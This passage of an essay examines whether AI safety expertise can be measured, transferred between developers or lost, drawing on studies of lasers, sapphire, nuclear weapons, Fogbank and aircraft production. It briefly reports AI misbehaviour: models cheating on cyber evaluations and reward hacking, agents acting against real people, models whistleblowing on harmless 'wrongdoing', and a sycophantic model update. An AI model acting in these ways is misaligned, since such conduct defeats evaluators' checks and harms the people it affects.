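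The share price is no better a measure of safety expertise. Hunter notes the enormous gap between the physical assets of companies such as Microsoft and their market value, and analysts sometimes treat such a gap as the value of everything intangible. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gives an estimated price of $70 to $78 a share. The 801 million shares the company was selling would bring in $56.1 billion before costs at the bottom of that range and $62.5 billion at the top, although its staff would be the same at either price.

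### Two teams of twenty

Two illustrative safety teams show how much these measures can miss. In both, each member has a 10% chance of leaving in any year.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 | 20 |
| Replacement cost | $7 million | $7 million |
| Departures last year | 2 | 2 |
| Papers last year | 12 | 12 |
| Index grade of the company | C+ | C+ |
| Members who can tell when a low score is wrong | 4 | 1 |

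If people leave independently, the chance that Team A loses all four of its experts within a year is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Team B's chance of losing its only expert is 1 in 10. If only that expert left, Team B would report 95% retention, which is better than last year. But it might then repeat the newcomer's mistake in the earlier hacking example and pass a model that needed stronger safeguards.

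Team A's figure understates its risk, because colleagues often leave together. If there is also a 2% chance that the whole team leaves in a given year, Team A's risk rises to about 2% and Team B's to about 12%. Team A is still much safer, but adding a fifth or sixth expert would barely reduce its risk.

Team B's manager could discover the problem fairly easily, for instance by sending the expert on holiday for a month and then having somebody check the others' conclusions. A developer could therefore quantify and report the difference between the teams, for example by scoring how much knowledge each departure would take. Outsiders can't infer this difference from the measures in the first five rows, and the manager may not think to look for it while the expert is there and the results are good.

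### Measuring the skill itself

In medicine, one measure does track this kind of skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and spotting a flat one in a fold of the bowel takes the kind of trained eye Polanyi described. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of screening examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Corley and colleagues (2014) compared 136 American specialists and found rates from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each additional percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk that the patient would develop bowel cancer before the next examination was due.

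The researchers could measure the doctors' skill without anyone putting it into words, but they needed many similar cases (more than 300,000 examinations) and a way to find out later who had become ill. Safety evaluators have neither, because a developer releases a few major models a year, each different from the last, and may never learn that a model it passed had a dangerous ability that nobody used.

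Developers could create their own cases by planting faults in tests or models and counting how many a team finds. Comparing teams reliably would take many faults. If one team catches 80% of such faults and another catches 60%, the weaker team would tie or win about one time in ten with 20 planted faults each. A study would need about 80 faults per team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. People can also plant only the faults they think of, so the exercise is least able to test how well a team catches the surprises that matter most.

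That is a practical limit, though the encyclopedia's phrase "escaping quantification" suggests that measurement is impossible in principle. Standfield, who thought intangibles could be measured, was closer to the truth. The encyclopedia's claim does hold in the narrower sense that nobody has shown that any figure now in a developer's accounts, its filings or the public indices rises and falls with how well its safety staff do their work.

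## Can safety know-how be passed to another organisation?

The encyclopedia entry's third claim is that nobody can transfer a competitive intangible. An engineer can't sign over the ability to spot faults, but another organisation might acquire it in some other way. Nobody has followed an AI safety method from one developer to another closely enough to say how much of the know-how carries over, though researchers have done this for lasers, crystals, office procedures and stock analysts.

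### Learning to build a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is an early study by the sociologist who later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed staff at all seven and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from.

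Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though these were plentiful and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Four of the 12 links Collins mapped involved somebody moving between laboratories for a long period. Every laboratory that taught another had built the laser itself. Collins twice heard of attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

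Some of the difficulty was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't volunteer anything the visitors hadn't thought to ask about.

The builders also didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large capacitor that a circuit diagram shows connected to the laser's top electrode. A newcomer would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, leaving its lead too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would build a frame to hold it close to the electrode. Other instructions were more precise than they needed to be. One laboratory couldn't machine its electrodes to the equations it had received, while another had filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American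 laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved the first laboratory perhaps six months and £2,000.

Two Canadian firms bought patent rights to versions of the laser. The inventors also gave them engineers' drawings and continuing advice, which suggests that the rights alone were not enough to start manufacturing.

Collins acknowledged that the laser was an unusually good case for the argument, because the field was new and few people had picked up the skills as students. Laboratories could also tell when they had failed to learn, because a laser either works or doesn't. A safety team that copies another team's testing method badly still gets a score, so it may not realise that it has failed.

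### Measuring sapphire

Collins's second study is closer to AI evaluation because it concerns a measurement. If you set a sapphire crystal vibrating, it rings like a bell, and its quality factor, *Q*, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. At frequency *f*, the vibration falls to about 37% of its starting size in a time

*τ* = *Q* / (π*f*).

Physicists wanted a material with a high *Q*, meaning that its vibrations die away slowly, for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. For some 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported *Q* values of up to 400 million in sapphire, but nobody elsewhere had got much above 50 million. In a small crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second, vibrations take about 53 minutes to die down at a *Q* of 400 million and about 7 minutes at 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reports that some Western scientists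 had begun to doubt the Russian results.

Most mistakes in this experiment make the reading too low, because they let energy leak out through the clamp, the remaining air and the thread that holds the crystal. A low reading can therefore be due to a poor crystal or an unskilled experimenter. Evaluators face the same ambiguity when a model gets a low score on a test for dangerous abilities.

In summer 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high *Q*. The Glasgow team then spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a crystal that Checkhov had left behind. They reached a *Q* of only about 20 million, and then learned by email that the crystal wasn't very good. They kept going because they had watched Checkhov work and trusted the results. Checkhov returned in summer 1999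 with another crystal, and after another week they measured a *Q* of more than 100 million. By September a member of the Glasgow team had repeated the measurement at Stanford with nobody from Moscow present.

The Glasgow team learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread, to use fine silk instead of steel piano wire, and to save time by making trial runs in a weaker vacuum. They also learned about the fatty film between thread and crystal. The Russians had already published that it was important, but no words existed for the right amount. Checkhov sometimes applied the grease by running the thread across the bridge of the nose or behind an ear, and the Glasgow team found that only some people had suitable skin.

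Team members thought the most important lesson was patience. They had tended to accept a value after a morning of consistent runs, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before believing it. An evaluator similarly has to decide how long to keep trying before accepting that a model can't do something. Collins suggested that scientists publish how hard a result was to get, including how many months and attempts the first success took. Evaluators could report the same for elicitation.

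Personal contact wasn't the only possible way to replicate the Russian results. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had done so independently. But the Western laboratories had been able to read about the method for years, and Glasgow succeeded only after working alongside people from Moscow for three weeks.

### Spreading a practice within a company

*Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) tested whether know-how spreads slowly mainly because people don't want to share it or be taught. It looked at transfers inside companies, where secrecy and legal obstacles matter less. Eight companies identified 122 attempts to copy a practice from one unit to another. The 38 practices included software development procedures and appraisals of managers by their staff. Szulanski collected 271 questionnaires from the units that had the practice, the units that received it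 and third parties.

The analysis compared nine possible barriers with five measures of how difficult the transfer had been. It used canonical correlation, which chooses a weight for each item so that the weighted total of the barriers tracks the weighted total of the difficulties as closely as possible. The two totals had a correlation of 0.87. These are the weights of the three largest barriers and the two that concern motivation:

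| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| The receiving unit lacked the background to absorb the practice | 0.54 |
| Nobody fully understood why the practice worked | 0.34 |
| The two units had a distant or laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| The receiving unit lacked motivation | 0.18 |
| The source unit lacked motivation | 0.05 |

The first three barriers, which concern knowledge and contact, outweighed motivation. But only 87 questionnaires were complete enough for the main analysis, and the sample left out some of the worst failures because abandoned transfers were hard to find. Szulanski also warned that the correlations don't prove causation. People may be more willing to say that a practice was hard to understand than that they didn't want to adopt it.

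Rival AI developers have stronger reasons to withhold know-how than two units of one company do, so motivation probably matters more between them. But willingness to share wouldn't be enough. A new government institute given a leading developer's entire testing manual would get much more out of it if some of the institute's staff had already run evaluations.

### Moving alone or with a team

Hiring an expert seems a simple way to acquire know-how. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) examined how well this works for stock analysts, who research companies and advise investors. The study followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars were analysts ranked among the best in their industry by the magazine *Institutional Investor*, which surveys professional investors.

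In the year after changing banks, 46% of the analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. It fell most for those who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. Analysts who moved between banks with similar resources did worse for two years and then caught up with those who had stayed.

Analysts who moved with colleagues did better than those who moved alone. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found no significant decline in performance, in the short or long term, among those who moved with teammates. This fits the idea that some of what looks like one person's skill belongs to a group. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a bank that hires a whole team may also support it better.

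The average decline may overstate how much skill the analysts lost. People earn a top ranking partly through luck, so some would have slipped without moving, although the study compared movers with analysts who stayed. The rankings also reflect good service to clients, which depends on a bank's sales staff and systems. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in less than an hour. A safety researcher who moves to a smaller developer could have the same trouble if the new employer has less computing power or poorer tools for reading transcripts.

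### Safety researchers who changed developers

Anthropic is the best-known case of AI know-how moving with a team. Its seven founders, who had all worked at or with OpenAI, started the company in 2021. Several had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then rewards the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, had published an early version in 2017. In spring 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper on language models they had trained this way. OpenAI kept the method when Anthropic gained it, whereas a company that assigns a patent no longer owns it.

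Know-how in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, also moved from one developer to another. At OpenAI, Chris Olah led work tracing how image-recognition models combine simple features into complex ones. After Olah co-founded Anthropic, a team there applied the same approach to language models.

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI that is smarter than people, moved to Anthropic. He said his new team's work would include weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of whether a weaker model can usefully supervise a stronger one. His team at OpenAI had published a paper on this five months earlier. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic that August to work on alignment and left after about six months. In the other direction, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead its preparations for dangerous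 capabilities.

These careers are good evidence that researchers take their research programmes with them when they move. They are much weaker evidence about skill, since nobody measured how well the researchers worked before and after moving. Anthropic might also have adopted some of the methods without hiring them, because its staff could read the papers. Some safety practices spread without anyone changing jobs. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A rival can quickly copy the structure of such a document, but it then needs people who can run the tests the document requires.

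### Licence-and-hire deals

In a licence-and-hire deal, a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key people without buying the start-up. Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in March 2024 had four steps:

1. Microsoft paid for a licence to use Inflection's models. According to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, this cost $620 million.
2. It paid another $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring.
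3. The founders and 70 employees left Inflection for Microsoft.
4. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors and carried on as a separate company.

A contract between the two companies could settle the first two steps, but the third needed each employee to accept a job.

| What the buyer wants | How it gets it | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Use of code, weights and patents | Licence | The start-up |
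| Freedom from a lawsuit over the hiring | Waiver | The start-up |
| The team's skill | Job offers, and pay that rewards staying | Each employee |

According to Van Caenegem, labour markets rather than knowledge markets determine how tacit knowledge moves. Suppose a developer makes a deal to hire the staff of a safety-testing start-up whose judgement rests on four evaluators. If each evaluator independently has an 80% chance of accepting, the chance of getting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. But colleagues usually talk before deciding, so it is more likely that nearly all of them will join or hardly any will.

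Later deals followed the same pattern. Google paid $2.7 billion in August 2024 for a non-exclusive licence from Character.AI and rehired its co-founder Noam Shazeer, according to Consilium Law. In July 2025 Google took a non-exclusive licence from Windsurf, which made a coding tool, and hired its two co-founders and some researchers. Within days another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf, including its intellectual property, brand and remaining staff. Cognition therefore owned the product without employing the people who had led its development.

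Nvidia has made the largest recent deals. In December 2025 it licensed chip designs from Groq and hired several executives, including the founder. Two US senators who wrote to Nvidia about the deal put the price at $20 billion (Warren and Blumenthal, 2026), though Reuters has given $17 billion. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software that the start-up Poolside uses to build models, and to hire 109 of its staff (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*). Neither deal was mainly about safety, and the prices don't show how much Nvidia valued the people, because a buyer may prefer to call most of the payment a licence fee whatever it values most.

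Because the licence is non-exclusive, the start-up can still use its technology, but it may have trouble doing so. Groq has been raising $650 million to rebuild around its remaining team, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. In early 2026, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal complained to US competition authorities that big companies were taking the star talent and technology and "discarding the rest by the wayside".

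Competition authorities have had to decide whether hiring a team can amount to buying a business. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could, treating Inflection's team and know-how, together with the licence, as part of a business that Microsoft had acquired. It cleared the deal because it saw little threat to competition. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but took no decision after the member states that had asked for an investigation withdrew their requests. Germany's competition authority agreed that it was a merger but found that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for the authority to review it.

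American authorities moved later. In January 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The Justice Department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information about Groq. According to The Next Web, a case would be hard to prove, because the test in American merger law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to undo the deal. Undoing it would be difficult anyway, because Nvidia's engineers would keep what they have learned from Groq's engineers even if Nvidia gave up the licence.

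### Export controls

Governments also restrict the movement of know-how, whether or not anyone owns it. Under American export rules, revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An employer needs a licence to do this if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. The rule covers explaining the technology aloud and letting the person inspect equipment in a way that reveals it. It exempts published information and, in most cases, basic research, and it doesn't apply to people with permanent residence in the United States.

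This "deemed export" rule covers specific technical information, so it would apply more naturally to a secret method for making advanced chips than to an evaluator's general sense of when a test is broken. Another American rule, from October 2022, comes closer to controlling skill. It requires Americans to get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China, even if they bring no American equipment or documents.

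China bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence to export others. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies to the list requiring a licence, including speech synthesis and personalised content recommendation. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was then under American pressure to sell the app's US business, and the change meant it might need Beijing's permission to include the recommendation algorithm in a sale. China's general rules on technology exports cover technical services as well as patent transfers, so sending engineers abroad to help a customer can count as an export.

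Both governments license explanations and technical help because these can transfer know-how. But nobody can assign know-how like a patent, so officials have to regulate who explains the work to whom and who goes to help with it.

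## Can safety know-how be lost?

A developer can lose safety know-how if the people who have it stop practising it or leave before teaching anyone else, although the encyclopedia entry is right that no legal act can extinguish a skill. The developer may not notice the loss until it next needs the skill, whereas a surrendered patent ends on a known date.

### Nuclear weapons design

The best-known argument that people could lose a whole technology by not passing on tacit knowledge concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from experienced designers, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A country could still build them again, but this would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

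The study, which also appears as a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, drew on interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. They said a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. One designer tried to put everything designers knew into a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic".

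Early atomic bomb projects offer some evidence that unwritten skill matters. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but its team still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, although more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Producing plutonium took up much of that time, though, so these figures are an imprecise measure of how long the design work took. The laboratory staff MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed also had a motive to stress unwritten skill, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged both problems, but responded to the second by pointing out that the few staff who favoured a ban didn't deny that such skill mattered.

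The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958. Some senior staff left, and those who remained came to trust their computer programs more. One interviewee recalled that people began "to lose touch with reality". After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the designers had badly underestimated how radioactive decay affected one ingredient, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile. They might have made the same mistake without the pause. But during the pause they grew more confident without tests to check their judgement, so they would have had trouble noticing if it was getting worse.

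### Fogbank

America's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), later lost the ability to make Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 submarine warhead. The plants that made Fogbank in the 1980s closed in the 1990s, and the agency needed more when it began refurbishing the warheads in 2000. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left.

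In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby. Part of the $24 million went to maintaining technicians' skills during the standby.

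GAO blamed poor management by the National Nuclear Security Administration as well as lost knowledge. The agency had recognised the risk in 2000 and planned for it, but it opened the new factory about a year late, which halved the time for relearning the process. It also let work at a pilot plant lapse when other programmes needed the money. It had shelved plans for a substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again, although its review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against that assumption.

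A 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal gave a further reason for the trouble with Fogbank. Modern cleaning methods were removing an impurity from one of the ingredients that turned out to be essential. The original workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written it down or told their successors. They had been making good Fogbank partly by accident, and the agency could have kept making it as long as it didn't change the process.

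The loss wasn't permanent. In a reply published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency said it had resolved all the problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Better records can make a closure less damaging. Workers at Rocky Flats, a closed plant that made the plutonium cores of warheads, documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that its staff still use those records to make decisions.

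### How fast does experience fade?

The clearest measurements come from an aircraft factory. Manufacturers usually need less labour for each plane as they gain experience. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took about a sixth of the labour of the first. Labour per plane then rose again, which an ordinary learning curve can't explain.

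Lockheed's output had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and a manufacturer that lays off workers in a slump often can't get the same people back. Benkard therefore used a model, introduced by Argote, Beckman and Epple in 1990, in which experience fades unless people keep practising. In its simplest form,

*E*ₜ = *r* *E*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ,

where *E*ₜ is the experience an organisation has in this period, *r* is the share of last period's experience that it retains, and *q*ₜ is new practice. Benkard estimated that Lockheed retained about 96% a month, so 61% of the experience it had at the start of a year survived to the end. Adding forgetting to the model removed more than three quarters of the variation that the ordinary learning curve had left unexplained. On these estimates, a year's stoppage would have raised the labour needed for the next plane by roughly 40%.

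The data couldn't show how much of the loss came from individuals forgetting and how much from people leaving. Some of it may have happened without anyone leaving the company, because the union contract let workers move up into vacancies or displace junior colleagues during layoffs. A single opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

As an illustration, suppose a safety team runs 4 evaluation campaigns a quarter and retains 80% of its experience from one quarter to the next. Its experience levels off at 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 units, where it gains as much as it loses each quarter. Now suppose the developer stops the campaigns for a year, perhaps because its priorities change or because AI models take over the testing, and the team then resumes at the old pace.

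| Experience (illustrative) | Start | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaigns | 20 | 16 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Four campaigns a quarter again | 8.2 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 15.2 |

The year without practice leaves the team with about 8 units, and after another year of normal work it is still about 25% short of where it began. These results depend heavily on the retention rate, which nobody has estimated for an AI safety team. At Lockheed's rate of about 88% per quarter, the team would settle at 35 units and still have 21 after the year off. In the model, experience declines gradually, but a team with only one expert can lose most of what it knows on the day that person resigns.

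### The colleagues who stay

A departure can also affect the work of the people left behind. This effect is hard to measure from resignations, because people often resign from teams that are already in trouble. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) avoided this problem by studying 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research. It followed 5,267 of their co-authors and compared them with similar scientists whose own leading co-author had not died.

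After the star's death, the co-authors' output of papers, adjusted for journal standing, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The drop took three or four years to become statistically significant. It wasn't significantly larger among the closest or most recent collaborators, so the star's absence from joint projects can't fully explain it. It was larger among co-authors who worked on topics similar to the star's. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, and found no sign that lost connections to funding were responsible.

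Researchers can publish less without becoming less skilled, and a field can benefit from the loss of a dominant figure. After a star scientist dies, scientists who never collaborated with the star publish about 8% more in that field, and a disproportionate share of their papers become highly cited. A safety researcher who changes jobs can still publish and talk to former colleagues, within the limits of a confidentiality agreement. If losing a safety lead had an effect of this size, the developer probably wouldn't notice, because nobody could detect a slow 5% decline in a team of ten.

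### OpenAI's disbanded teams

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known AI safety team to have been broken up. The company announced the team in July 2023, promised it 20% of the computing power secured by then, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other research groups.

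Leike wrote at the time that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team never received the share of computing power OpenAI had promised. If so, the team had been getting less practice than planned for some time before OpenAI dissolved it.

OpenAI has reorganised several related teams since then.

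| Team | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | Disbanded in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left |
| Model Behavior | Shaping the models' personality and reducing sycophancy | Merged into the larger post-training group in 2025, with about 14 researchers |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | Disbanded by February 2026, with its few members reassigned |

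A count of disbanded teams would exaggerate the loss of safety skill. Mission Alignment mostly worked on communication, so ending it probably had little effect on OpenAI's ability to test a model. Moving the Model Behavior researchers closer to the people who train the models may even have spread their skill, though it could also have caused the kind of disruption Benkard described at Lockheed.

The Superalignment team's technical work is a better test. Twelve people wrote its paper on weak-to-strong generalisation. Leike and some of the others moved to Anthropic, so OpenAI lost much of what they knew, but the field did not. Two who stayed, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, helped write OpenAI's March 2025 study of how to catch reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning, so OpenAI kept or rebuilt at least some of the team's ability. Sutskever's know-how is harder to trace because the company he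 founded next, Safe Superintelligence, published almost no research in its first year.

The evidence that these departures caused the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is poor. The Superalignment team researched future systems and wasn't in charge of testing each release. Some of the staff who did test the update had sensed a problem.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI lost an ability it had before May 2024. To find out, someone would have to give its staff a task from that time and compare the results. Rerunning the old experiments wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI had released code for them and it is harder to judge which experiment to do next. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, since the nuclear weapons agency's trouble with Fogbank became clear only when it tried to make the material again.

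### Does old know-how matter in a fast-moving field?

Some of this loss may be harmless, because know-how about AI goes out of date quickly. A prompt that got the most out of a 2023 model is of little use now, and so are a feel for that model's quirks and the token limits evaluators once set for cyber tests. A newcomer without the old habits might even do better.

The objection doesn't apply to more general skills. Evaluators still need to question a low score, recognise a fault that isn't on the checklist, and judge when to stop trying to elicit an ability. Lessons from old accidents can also stay useful. Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to the training signal more than once, so the lessons staff could have learned from the first case still applied several models later.

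Benkard measured forgetting separately from experience going out of date. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the TriStar, only about 70% of the experience of building one version carried over to the other. This loss was in addition to the monthly forgetting. The two versions were quite similar, and Lockheed built them in the same plants. Successive AI models may differ more, but nobody has measured how much of an evaluator's experience carries over from one to the next.

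Rapid change also makes regular practice more important. If the illustrative safety team retained only 50% of its experience each quarter, it would settle at 8 units and have half a unit left after a year off. Within a year of resuming, it would be back to about 7.5 units. Skills that go out of date fast are therefore easy to lose but can be regained fairly quickly. General judgement probably takes longer to build. If it takes about as long as the five years a weapons designer needed to become useful, a developer that loses it will have to release many models before regaining it.

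## How much of it can be written down, and what is withheld?

A developer can guard against losing know-how by writing it down, as the workers at Rocky Flats did. How well this works for AI safety depends on why so much of the know-how is unpublished. Some of it may be impossible to put into words, some has not been written down because nobody has found the time, and some is in documents that the developer keeps private.

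### Tacit, or not worth writing down?

Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, complained that other economists used "tacit" too loosely. According to Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, the three divided knowledge into what people have put into words, what they could but haven't, and what nobody could. They set the last kind aside as "not very interesting" and argued that much supposedly tacit knowledge is merely unwritten.

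Their argument relies on a codebook, the shared set of terms and standards that readers need to make sense of a document. Experts may know their codebook so well that they never open it, and a visitor who never sees it used may wrongly conclude that the skill is tacit. Other groups have no codebook because their members have never disagreed about the work openly enough to need one. Anthropic's first accident with exposed reasoning may be an example, since a single dispute about whether to keep the reasoning out of training might have produced a written rule.

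For Cowan and colleagues, whether people write something down depends on the costs and benefits. Here is an illustrative case. A tester needs three weeks to write a guide to one kind of evaluation and a week a year to keep it current. The guide saves each newcomer a week, and the team hires two newcomers a year. If the guide stays useful for *T* years, the team gains

2*T* − *T* − 3 = *T* − 3 weeks.

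The guide therefore saves a developer more time than it takes only if it lasts more than three years, which few guides to testing AI models will, so a developer that considers only its own savings won't write it. But if 20 organisations each hire two newcomers a year and all use the guide, the gain over *T* years is 39*T* − 3 weeks, and the time saved exceeds the time spent after about a month.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, replied that this argument blurs the distinction between knowledge about the world and skill. They thought people could rarely write down a whole body of knowledge without losing something, and they doubted that writing things down is always progress. Kimble gives the example of Xerox, which in its early attempts to manage its knowledge recorded how it thought people should do their work and ignored what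 they had learned on the job. What they had learned later turned out to be vital. Kimble also describes Paul Duguid's objection that if readers need a codebook to understand a document, they may need another to understand the codebook. This objection resembles Ryle's argument about rules.

### Writing down how to test a model

Inspect, the evaluation software that UK AISI released in 2024, is one of the most widely used attempts to put AI testing practice into a shareable form. AISI's *Inspect* documentation divides an evaluation into three main parts. A dataset contains the questions, with target answers or grading guidance. Solvers put the questions to the model and can add prompts or tools. Scorers grade the results. The introductory example, which tests whether a model can work out that a character in a story has a false belief, takes less than a page of code.

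Inspect saves its users a lot of work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. But users still have to choose a test relevant to the danger they care about, and according to the documentation, sophisticated evaluations often need custom scorers.

Inspect also left out much of what UK AISI had learned about running evaluations. In June 2026 the institute published an *Engineering Playbook* on the rest of its infrastructure, including how to isolate untrusted code, track calls to model providers and host very large models. It described this work as "invisible, rarely documented", and said every team attempting serious evaluation had to develop it from scratch. This is good evidence for Cowan and colleagues, because UK AISI was able to write this know-how down once it had a reason to.

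The playbook's publishers called it a snapshot, and some of their own practices soon changed. On 1 October, UK AISI described recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. It had already disclosed the incident in which its agents acted against real people and organisations, and in July it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Inspect Scout, the institute's open tool for analysing transcripts, can help evaluators search for cheating, but they still have to decide whether an unfamiliar shortcut counts.

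Anthropic has published tools that automate more of the work. A user of Petri, released in October 2025, describes a situation in ordinary language. One AI model then simulates the people and tools in that situation while interacting with the model under test, and another scores the transcript for signs of problems such as deception. Anthropic supplied 111 starting scenarios and tried them on 14 models. Bloom, released that December, generates the scenarios itself from a description of a single behaviour.

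Tools such as Petri let a small team run more conversations than it could write by hand, but the team still needs to know what to be suspicious of. In Anthropic's trial of Petri, some models tried to report wrongdoing by their employer even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. If nobody had thought to test a harmless version, a team might have mistaken the same behaviour for good ethical judgement.

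### Writing down how to train one

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, is probably the fullest public account of the daily work of training a model. It describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a small language model, including the mistakes. Staff restarted the run about 1 trillion tokens into a planned 11 trillion because the model was scoring worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage, although the usual measure of training progress had looked normal. Processors that each held part of the model had all started from the same random seed, a number that should have differed between them, and this had caused the poor scores.

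Hugging Face learned to check the seeds only after training on a trillion tokens, but anyone can now learn this from its playbook in a few minutes. Recognising that the scores were disappointing took more experience than checking the seeds does, and the next bug will have a different cause. Experiments and debugging used 161,280 hours of processor time, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Readers can use the results of those experiments, but will have to repeat many of them if their model is much larger or uses different data. The playbook is mainly about making a model capable, and no frontier developer has published anything as candid about how it makes a model safe.

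Published safety frameworks list dangers to test for and steps to take when a model becomes too capable, but they leave a lot of judgement to the reader. METR's comparison quotes the thresholds for biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, while OpenAI's was whether it could provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft distinguished "some assistance" to an existing expert from "meaningful uplift". Deciding whether a particular model's help is meaningful could take a team months.

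Microsoft defended qualitative thresholds, saying that understanding of the risks was still developing. xAI and Magic, a coding start-up, relied more on benchmark scores. Using scores avoids arguments about the word "meaningful", but somebody still has to choose the benchmark and the passing score.

Who wrote these documents also fits the economists' account, because each organization had a reason to count other people's savings as well as its own. UK AISI is a public body that wants other evaluators to do well. Hugging Face benefits when more people train open models, and Anthropic benefits when outsiders find faults in its models before criminals do.

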